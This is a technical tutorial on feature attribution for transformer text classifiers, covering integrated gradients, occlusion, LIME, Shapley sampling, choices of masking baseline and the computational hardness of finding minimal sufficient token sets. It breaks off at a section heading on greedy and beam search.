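# Feature attribution for transformer sequence classifiers: learned continuous masks and discrete token masking

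## What does it mean for a token to matter to a classifier?

Feature attribution explains a model's output by scoring the parts of its input. A sequence classifier reads a sequence of units, such as the words of a film review or short runs of letters in a stretch of DNA, and assigns the sequence to one of a few classes. Attribution gives each unit a score for how much it contributed to the assigned class.

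Many of these classifiers are transformers, like large language models, but they are smaller and output a label instead of text. They filter spam, moderate posts and sort support tickets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised decision models, while a large language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. However, these classifiers do not give reasons for their labels, and they can reach the right label for a bad reason. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scored the words behind the decisions of a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" triggered the label "yes/no".

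### From a review to a probability

Suppose a classifier labels reviews positive or negative, and it is given the review "slow start, but funny and moving". It first splits the text into tokens. BERT, a Google model that many text classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split. This review becomes seven tokens, counting the comma, and BERT adds [CLS] at the front and the separator [SEP] at the end.

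Every token has an index in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding in a table. In the smaller version of BERT, this embedding is a vector of 768 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order, and a third that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to.

These summed vectors go through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. The central step in each layer is attention, which rebuilds every token's vector out of information from the whole sequence. In the original design, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each vector yields a query, a key and a value. The query of one token meets the keys of all the others in a dot product, a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights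 multiply the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard average and spread, once after attention and once after the small feed-forward network that follows it.

After one layer, the vector at "funny" already contains some information from "slow" and "but". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, gives this mixing as the likely reason that attention weights make poor explanations. A high weight on the vector at "funny" also applies to the information that vector contains from other words.

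Classifiers usually reduce the tokens' final vectors to a single vector by taking either the one at [CLS] or the mean over all tokens. BERT uses the [CLS] vector, although *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes that the other tokens' vectors also carry information about the whole sentence. The classifier then multiplies the single vector by a matrix to get one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, it might give the review a 0.94 probability of being positive.

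An attribution should make clear whether it scores a token as an input or the token's vectors inside the network, because their importance can differ. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found that a BERT sentiment classifier could do without [CLS] and [SEP] as inputs, even though their vectors inside the network mattered more than any others. Feature attribution usually scores the inputs.

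### A quarter of a token

Token numbers are only labels, so arithmetic on them is meaningless. Suppose "funny" is number 8,000 in the vocabulary. A quarter of 8,000 is 2,000, but token 2,000 is some unrelated word piece, not a weaker version of "funny".

The embedding is another matter. Multiply its 768 numbers by 0.25 and the result is a vector with the same direction and a quarter of the length, which every later step of the network can process. Slide the factor from 1 down to 0 and the probability of "positive" changes smoothly along the way, so it has a slope, and a slope is what gradient-based training needs. (Whether the network treats a quarter-length "funny" as a weakly present word is a separate question; it never met one in training.)

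A mask puts this into a list with one value per token. In a hard mask the values are only 0, for hidden, or 1, for kept. In a soft mask they may lie anywhere between. Something also has to stand in for whatever the mask hides, and this is the baseline: a zero vector, a [MASK] token or a padding token, among other choices. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use padding tokens and blend them with the input as follows:

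x̃ᵢ = λᵢ·xᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)·bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, bᵢ the baseline and λᵢ the mask value. At λᵢ = 0.25, the classifier receives a mix of one quarter the embedding of "funny" and three quarters the padding embedding. If the baseline is the zero vector, the formula simply multiplies the token's embedding by λᵢ.

This difference between numbers and embeddings leads to two families of methods. The first hides whole tokens, runs the classifier again and records what changed. It needs only the classifier's outputs and uses only sequences of real tokens, but there is no gradient to guide the search from one hard mask to a better one. The second trains a soft mask by gradient descent, which adjusts all the mask values together in small steps. It needs access to the embeddings and gradients, and it runs the classifier on blended embeddings that don't correspond to any possible text.

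### What gradients measure

Gradients also give attributions, without any mask. The simplest method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each number in the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this method to images and interpreted a large derivative as a sign that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Input-times-gradient multiplies each input number by its derivative. The product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that number went to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box*. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the number's current value and zero.

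Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit for a rise that it alone caused. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the slopes on the way:

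IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients scores the input x by integrating the gradient of the classifier's output F along a straight line from a baseline x′ to x. For text, the baseline is usually a sequence of zero embeddings. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are normally enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the full difference in output between the input and the baseline. The method's inventors argued that it is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Counterexamples were later found, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

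All three methods return 768 numbers for "funny", but the reader wants one. The numbers are commonly combined by taking their mean or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and the choice matters. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran input-times-gradient on a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over five tests of explanation quality, the method scored 0.796 with the norm and 0.364 with the mean. However, the norm is never negative, so a word that moves the classifier towards "positive" and a word that moves it away can receive the same score.

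### Enough, needed, or a share of the credit

An attribution always depends on a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a list of contributions, one per input feature, to the output at an input x compared with a baseline x′. They justify the baseline by appealing to how people blame a cause, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. This doesn't specify which comparison to make. The probabilities below are invented, but the pattern is ordinary.

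| Tokens left in the review | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.94 |
| All except "funny" | 0.92 |
| All except "moving" | 0.91 |
| All except "funny" and "moving" | 0.21 |
| Only "funny" and "moving" | 0.90 |
| Only "funny" | 0.88 |

The word "funny" is enough for the prediction by itself, but neither "funny" nor "moving" is needed when the other is present. Removing "funny" lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing "moving" lowers it by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.73. Because the classifier can use either word when the other is missing, a method that hides one token at a time will make it seem that the classifier barely uses either.

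A third task is to divide the credit among tokens. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by averaging a token's effect over the possible orders of adding tokens. In this example, "funny" and "moving" start hidden while the other five tokens stay in place. "Funny" adds 0.70 if it is revealed first (from 0.21 to 0.91) and 0.02 if it is revealed second, which averages to 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.37 for "moving", and the two values add up to the 0.73 gained by revealing both words.

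However, there is more than one reasonable way to split the credit. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, with both baselines at 0 and the inputs at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it alone determines the output along the straight path from the baselines to the inputs, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right, since no experiment on the function could settle it.

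A heat map with one colour per word hides these distinctions. It assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note but do not endorse in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The assumption fails in the review, and a single list of scores cannot answer all three questions. Brinner and Zarrieß encounter the same difficulty with masks. A mask that only has to preserve the prediction keeps the smallest set of strong tokens, which in the review is "funny". To include "moving", they must also require that the hidden tokens no longer indicate the class.

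Even a correct answer to the first question can mislead about how the classifier works. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* describes a model that determines whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence. A single digit is enough to preserve the model's prediction, so a search for the smallest sufficient input returns only that digit. But the model is nearly always right on new sequences, so it must count both digits.

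### Two formulas

The first two questions have standard measures, which DeYoung and colleagues adapted from earlier work for ERASER. Write p for the probability of the class that the classifier predicted on the full input x, and r for the top-scored tokens:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Sufficiency measures how much the prediction drops when only r remains, so despite the name, a low score is good. A high comprehensiveness score is good. For the review, with the top-ranked tokens "funny" and "moving" as r and the invented probabilities from the table, sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 and comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.21 = 0.73, both strong results. With "funny" alone as r, sufficiency is still good at 0.06, but comprehensiveness falls to 0.02. Both cases use the same token ranking with different cut-offs.

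The cut-off therefore needs a rule. One of ERASER's rules keeps as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in the dataset, so the measure of the model depends partly on how people annotate. Another averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Both comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier's confidence in its prediction rose when the tokens that supposedly supported it were removed. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two metrics as a starting point, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) has since shown how to inflate both without changing task performance.

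### Faithful and plausible

Both formulas are meant to capture faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually used. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people find convincing. Most readers asked to underline the words that make the review positive would choose "funny" and "moving". But if the training reviews that contained "but" mostly ended positively, and the classifier learned that pattern, an attribution that ranked "but" highest would be faithful even though it looked wrong to those readers.

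Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful the most dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the model's reasons. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and call for measuring it by degree instead of as pass or fail.

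Measurements of the two properties can rank the same methods differently. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways to score tokens for the same classifier. Attention weights agreed best with the passages that annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.259 for random scores. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, scored only 0.280. But LIME did better than attention on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 compared with 0.129.

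## How is importance measured by hiding whole tokens?

The simplest method that hides whole tokens is occlusion, also called leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time. Two other common methods, LIME and Shapley value sampling, hide many tokens at once and estimate each token's contribution from how the classifier's output varies with which tokens are hidden.

### Occlusion

For a text x of n tokens, occlusion has four steps:

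1. Run the classifier on the full text and record p(x), the probability of the predicted class.
2. Hide token i, leave the others in place, and run the classifier again to get p(x₋ᵢ).
3. Score the token by the difference, aᵢ = p(x) − p(x₋ᵢ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other token.

Hiding one token at a time takes n + 1 runs for a text of n tokens. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so even the longest text needs only 513 runs. No run depends on another, so a graphics card can process many of them together.

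Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, hid words in film reviews this way and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning the network did better without the word. In a review labelled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90. Li and colleagues used such words to find out what confuses a model, in this case praise inside a sentence that concedes a point.

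The scale used to measure a change in probability also affects the ranking. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 and a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 are both 0.01, but the first doubles the probability of error. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the first fall is 1.01 and the second is 0.06.

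### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For text, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random hard mask z′. First pick at random how many words to keep, then pick which ones.
2. Run the classifier on the masked text z and record its output f(z).
3. Give the result a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the masked text and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
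4. After N masks, fit a linear function of the mask by choosing the coefficients w that minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)².

Each word's coefficient is its attribution score. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K words to have nonzero coefficients. They select these words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. They also treat a text as a bag of words, so a word that occurs twice gets one score. In "a good cast but not a good film", both copies of "good" are hidden together.

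The user chooses N, the number of times LIME runs the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 runs to explain a random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. A transformer is slower to run. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) allowed each method about 1,000 runs per explanation, of which LIME used 996. According to their supplement, explaining 500 of their longest texts took 2.5 hours on one graphics card, or 18 seconds per text.

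Because the masks are random, the scores can change between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Long inputs give some reason for caution, because 5,000 draws cover the 128 possible masks for seven tokens many times over but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ masks for 100 tokens. A quick check is to run LIME twice with different random seeds and compare the top tokens.

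However, a larger sample cannot fix a poor fit if the classifier's output is far from linear even near the original text, because no set of coefficients will describe that output well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user.

### Shapley value sampling

With "funny" and "moving" there were only two orders to average over. For n tokens, write p(S) for the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of token i is then a sum over every set S of the other tokens:

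φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S ∪ {i}) − p(S) ]

The factor in front is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gain, players with identical effects get identical shares, a player with no effect gets zero, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a similar uniqueness result as the basis for SHAP, a widely used framework for additive attributions.

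The exact sum needs 2ⁿ runs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, estimate it by sampling. A common form of the procedure goes like this:

1. Hide every token and record the output.
2. Put the tokens in a random order.
3. Reveal them one by one in that order, run the classifier after each, and credit each token with the change it causes.
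4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders and average each token's credits.

This takes about m × n runs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a new order for every feature and every sample, which takes 2 × m × n runs.

| Procedure | Runs for n tokens | Runs for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 101 |
| LIME | N, set by the user | commonly 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |
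| Shapley sampling, 1,000 orders | about 1,000 × n | about 100,000 |

The number of orders needed depends on how much a token's gain varies between them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature put 99 per cent of estimates within 0.01 of the true value. In their experiments on small tables of data, about a thousand per feature gave a reasonably low error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. They considered the method a poor fit for models with several hundred features, after a dataset with 279 features, fewer than the tokens in a long film review, took their laptop more than an hour for a single explanation.

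Ignoring distant tokens is one way to reduce the computation. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) computes a token's value only from its interactions with a neighbourhood of tokens, so the number of model runs per token grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood rather than the length of the text. The method assumes that distant words rarely interact. This is reasonable for many phrases, but not for a review whose author opens with "I wanted to love this" and explains three sentences later why they didn't.

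### "Superb" or "excellent", "not" and "good"

Two words can be redundant, as "funny" and "moving" were. In the clearest case, a classifier outputs 1 for "positive" if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, hiding either one alone leaves the output at 1.

Hiding either word leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word's average contribution is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the full change of 1.

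Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "negative" if "not" and "good" are both present, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either word drops the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although hiding both words changes the output by only 1. Shapley values average the effect of adding each word over both possible orders. Adding the first word changes nothing and adding the second raises the output by 1, so each word scores 0.5.

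| | Either word is enough ("superb", "excellent") | Both words are needed ("not", "good") |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME coefficient of each word, all masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | +1 |

Shapley values fix occlusion's failure on "superb" and "excellent", but they give identical scores to two classifiers that work in opposite ways. LIME does the same if it weights the four possible masks equally and includes a constant term in the fit, because its coefficient for a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. If the weights favour masks that hide only one word, LIME's coefficients move towards the occlusion scores. The width σ therefore partly determines what the coefficients measure.

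The interaction in the last row separates the two cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define it as the gain from both words together minus the gain from each word alone. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the substitutes and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the pair that needs both. A Shapley value adds half of the pair's interaction to each word's own gain, so each word gets the same value in both cases, 1 − ½ = ½ for the substitutes and 0 + ½ = ½ for the pair that needs both.

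Real classifiers mix these patterns, so even the sign of a score can depend on the method. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.5 with neither word, 0.6 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "good" alone and 0.9 with "not good" (again invented numbers). Occlusion gives "good" a score of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, because adding it to "not" makes the review more negative. Its Shapley value is −0.05, the average of that +0.3 and the −0.4 change from adding "good" when "not" is absent. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only a colour on "good" can't tell which one it shows.

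### What to put in the gap

Researchers use at least six baselines to replace a hidden token, including zero vectors, [MASK] and padding. Each one changes more than the token's meaning.

| Replacement | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing: delete the token | Every later token moves to a new position, the text gets shorter and the grammar often breaks |
| The [MASK] token | Positions stay, but the classifier may never have met this token while learning its task |
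| A padding token | Positions stay, but padding normally fills up the end of a short text and not the middle of a sentence |
| A zero vector | Positions stay, but no token in the vocabulary has this embedding |
| Blocked attention | Positions stay, and the attention weights on the remaining tokens grow until they again sum to one |
| Words from a language model | The grammar mostly survives, but the new words bring meanings of their own |

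The first three and the last require only the ability to edit the text or tokens, while using a zero vector or blocking attention requires access to the model's internals. "Zero" also means different things in different papers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it means token number zero in the vocabulary, which is the padding token and has its own embedding. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses an actual vector of zeros.

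A comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" illustrates the trouble. Kim and colleagues found that replacing the comma before "great" with padding lowered a classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890. The comma says nothing about the film, so the fall probably comes from the odd input. Their alternative, input marginalisation, averages over the tokens that could plausibly stand in the gap:

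p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | x̃ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) × p(x̃ᵢ | x₋ᵢ)

Here x̃ᵢ is a candidate token. BERT, in its original role of predicting missing words, gives the likelihood p(x̃ᵢ | x₋ᵢ), and the classifier gives the probability of class y with that candidate in place. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the class probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" cuts the class probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so this candidate barely affects the average.

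Computed in full, the formula requires running the classifier about 30,000 times for each token in the text, once per vocabulary entry. Kim and colleagues reduce this number by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. On 500 film-review sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. This is consistent with the view that padding inflates the scores of unimportant words, although a word that people consider neutral may still affect the classifier's output.

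Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, measured how far the replacement alters the scores overall. They draw 100 replacements per word from BERT, run a RoBERTa classifier (RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT) on each, and subtract the average output from the original one. They then correlated these scores with ordinary occlusion scores for the same sentences:

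| Task | Correlation with deletion | Correlation with an "unknown word" token |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

These figures are low for what is nominally one method. Agreement is weakest on the grammar task, as one would expect, since deleting a word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical, which changes what the classifier is judging.

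One example sentence is "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier correctly labels negative. "Forced" scores high only with sampled replacements. When BERT replaces it with "old" or "cold", the classifier still predicts negative, but with "warm", "beautiful" or "sweet" the probability of "negative" drops below 0.001. When "forced" is deleted, "familiar" and "condescending" are enough to keep the label negative. Deletion measures whether the prediction depends on having a word in that position, while sampled replacement measures whether it depends on which word is there.

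Marginalisation can also miss words that matter to the classifier. If the context makes the hidden word almost certain, the language model nearly always samples that same word, so the score is close to 0 however heavily the classifier relies on it. Occlusion, by contrast, missed "superb" because "excellent" was enough to support the same prediction.

LIME and Shapley sampling require filling many gaps at once, which is even harder. Kim and colleagues note that BERT was trained to predict words with most of the sentence visible, so they replace no more than 20 per cent of the tokens when they test their scores.

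Hase and colleagues compared five replacements for hidden tokens under nearly equal conditions. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, hid a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens, and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. They hid the same tokens with each replacement, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement. Accuracy fell least with [MASK] and blocked attention. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK], and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Accuracy with marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement.

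Details in the supplement weaken that last result as evidence against language-model replacements. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over predictions from ten random masks per text for the other four replacements, but used a single mask for marginalisation, which was over ten times slower. A majority vote usually improves accuracy. Also, when a language model fills in 80 per cent of a review, the result is largely a new review, and the classifier may be right to change its label.

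The results for [MASK], blocked attention, deletion and zero vectors do not have this problem, and they support the authors' recommendation to use [MASK] or blocked attention with an ordinary classifier. But a replacement that disturbs the classifier less, as measured by accuracy, is not necessarily neutral. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier whose predictions shift towards "healthy" as masking increases, even when the tumour is still visible.

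A replacement can also change Shapley values without any such disturbance, by changing the output when every input is hidden. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which has the same structure as "superb" and "excellent", but they fill hidden positions with random 0s and 1s. With both inputs hidden, the expression still equals 1 three times out of four, so its average output is 0.75. The two inputs split the remaining 0.25 equally, so each gets 0.125, compared with 0.5 for "superb".

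### Single tokens or spans

A single token is often too small a unit to hide. Suppose the tokeniser splits "condescending" into three pieces. If only one piece is hidden at a time, the classifier may still recognise the word from the other two, so all three pieces score low. The same happens in a phrase such as "a complete waste of time", where the classifier can infer the hidden word from the rest.

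Colouring the top ten per cent of single tokens therefore tends to highlight scattered word pieces and commas, and to leave gaps in the middle of phrases. This gets worse when the replacement for a hidden token itself disturbs the classifier. When Kim and colleagues used padding as the replacement, for example, punctuation and the word "to" were among the tokens with high scores. Scattered highlights may still be correct, because a classifier may rely on scattered tokens. But single-token scores cannot distinguish that case from one where the classifier relies on a phrase and the remaining words make up for any one that is hidden.

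Hiding a span, meaning several neighbouring tokens at once, gives the phrase a score of its own:

a(i to j) = p(x) − p(x without tokens i to j)

Adding up single-token scores does not give the joint score, which is measured by hiding the tokens together. For "superb" and "excellent", the single scores add up to 0 but the joint score is 1. For "not" and "good", they add up to 2 and the joint score is also 1. Joint scores work equally well for words that are not neighbours, if one knows which words to try. With input marginalisation, computing a joint score means sampling a word for one gap and then using it to sample a word for the other, so that the two fit together. This multiplies the number of possible combinations.

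A text of 100 tokens contains 5,050 spans, so in practice people fix the unit beforehand as a word, a window of a few tokens or a sentence. A sentence's score cannot show which word mattered, and long spans tend to score higher than short ones because hiding them removes more of the text. But Harbecke and Alt suspect that classifiers of long texts barely react to the loss of a single word, in which case ranking words by occlusion would mostly rank noise.

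As a compromise, Partition SHAP divides the credit among groups of tokens first and then within each group, which takes far fewer runs than treating all tokens separately. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied it to a BERT model for detecting signs of dementia in transcribed speech, with a limit of 500 evaluations for each of 48 transcripts. They used it only to check whether the patterns they had found with integrated gradients depended on the method.

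### Language models

The same procedures work on large language models once one chooses an output number to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion for this setting as hiding a token or a span of the prompt and recording the change in the log-probability of a generated token. Each run takes more compute than with a small classifier, and each of the many tokens in an answer could be explained separately, so coarse units are attractive. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several attribution methods, one of which replaces whole sentences with end-of-text tokens and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Another, ReAGent, uses replacement words from RoBERTa to keep the input natural.

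Papers differ on what should replace a hidden token. When hiding the top-ranked tokens to test whether an attribution is right, *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with whitespace, while *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text as input, replaces words of the question with padding. *Tracing the Evidence* also reduces the number of model runs by sorting the tokens by score into at most 20 groups and hiding them a group at a time.

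*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zero and average embeddings as unnatural and uses a [MASK] token, which it claims introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. This claim is doubtful because most large language models are trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. Kim and colleagues excluded [MASK] from their comparison because their classifiers had not been trained with it, even though BERT had been pretrained with it.

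*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is better supported. Its model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so it has learned to read [MASK] as "no information here". Models that generate text from left to right have no such token, and they never learned what zero embeddings or padding mean.

Blocking attention to a token avoids having to choose a replacement for it. AtMan changes a token's attention scores before the softmax and measures the effect on the output. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the token's weight exactly zero, and the softmax spreads the weight over the remaining tokens, whose positions don't change. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts AtMan to Llama 3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download. Users of a commercial model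 that returns only text and probabilities can't change its attention scores, so they have to choose a replacement token.

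## Why is the smallest sufficient set of tokens hard to find?

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values give every token its own score. Another approach is to look for the smallest set of tokens that keeps the classifier's output close to the original. Write m for a hard mask over n tokens, |m| for the number of tokens it keeps, and p(m) for the probability of the originally predicted class when the classifier sees only those tokens. The problem is then:

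minimise |m| over all m in {0, 1}ⁿ, subject to p(x) − p(m) ≤ ε

The left side of the condition is the sufficiency score, and the user chooses the tolerance ε. This choice can change which set is the smallest sufficient one. In the invented review from earlier, keeping only "funny" lowers the probability by 0.06, so "funny" alone passes at ε = 0.10 but fails at ε = 0.05. Keeping both "funny" and "moving" lowers it by 0.04, so the pair passes at both tolerances.

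Papers define the sufficiency condition in slightly different ways. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* limits the divergence between the full class distributions before and after masking. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, only require the top class to stay the same. Hase and colleagues fix the number of tokens and look for the set of that size with the best sufficiency score.

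### Counting the masks

A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ masks. Hase and colleagues' random search ran a BERT classifier about 500,000 times in five hours on one graphics card, or 28 times a second. At that speed, trying every mask would take:

| Tokens | Masks | Time at 28 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 37 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.2 years |
| 250 | about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ | about 2 × 10⁶⁶ years |

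A thousand graphics cards would cut the time for 30 tokens to about 11 hours, but would make no practical difference for 250.

Starting with single tokens and working upwards helps because the search can stop at the first size at which a set passes. A text of 250 tokens has 31,375 sets of one or two tokens, which take 19 minutes to test. Going up to three tokens takes about 26 hours, and the sets of five alone would take nearly nine years. Exact search is therefore practical for a long text if one or two tokens are enough.

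With a fixed baseline, a search also can't rule out the subsets of a set that fails, because a smaller set may still pass. For example, "good" alone may keep a review classified as positive, even if adding "not" makes it negative.

### What complexity theory adds

The number of masks makes trying them all slow, but it doesn't rule out a faster method that skips most of them. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that such a method exists for every network. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether, for a model whose inputs are 0s and 1s, some set of at most k inputs determines the output regardless of the other inputs' values.

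The smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. It is enough to rank the inputs by how strongly each one supports the output and test the top k. For decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP. For networks with hidden layers, it belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed set is difficult for these networks, because it requires showing that no values of the inputs outside the set would change the output.

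The networks in these proofs use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, since it equals 1 only if both inputs are 1, and relu(1 − x) computes NOT. A network can combine these units to encode any logical formula, so a method that always found its smallest sufficient set would also solve hard logical problems. The difficulty comes from interactions between inputs, which is why a perceptron, whose inputs contribute separately, is easy to explain.

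Masking with a baseline is a more modest demand, since the hidden tokens get only one filling and a single run checks a proposed set. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set remains hard:

| What fills the gaps | Finding the smallest set in a ReLU network |
|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | NP-complete |
| Random draws, with the prediction surviving at a set probability | NPᴾᴾ-hard, believed harder than NP |
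| Any values within a set range | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

They also prove that approximating the smallest sufficient set for a fixed baseline is NP-hard, even within a factor of n^(1−δ) for any δ > 0. Keeping all n tokens is always sufficient, and that set is at most n times as large as the smallest one. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better approximation than the entire text in every case.

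These are worst-case results about ReLU networks, which may encode problems that no film-review classifier would learn. They also don't prove that the search needs exponential time. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that the limits do not directly determine the running time of heuristics, the methods people use in practice.

### Greedy removal, beam search and local search

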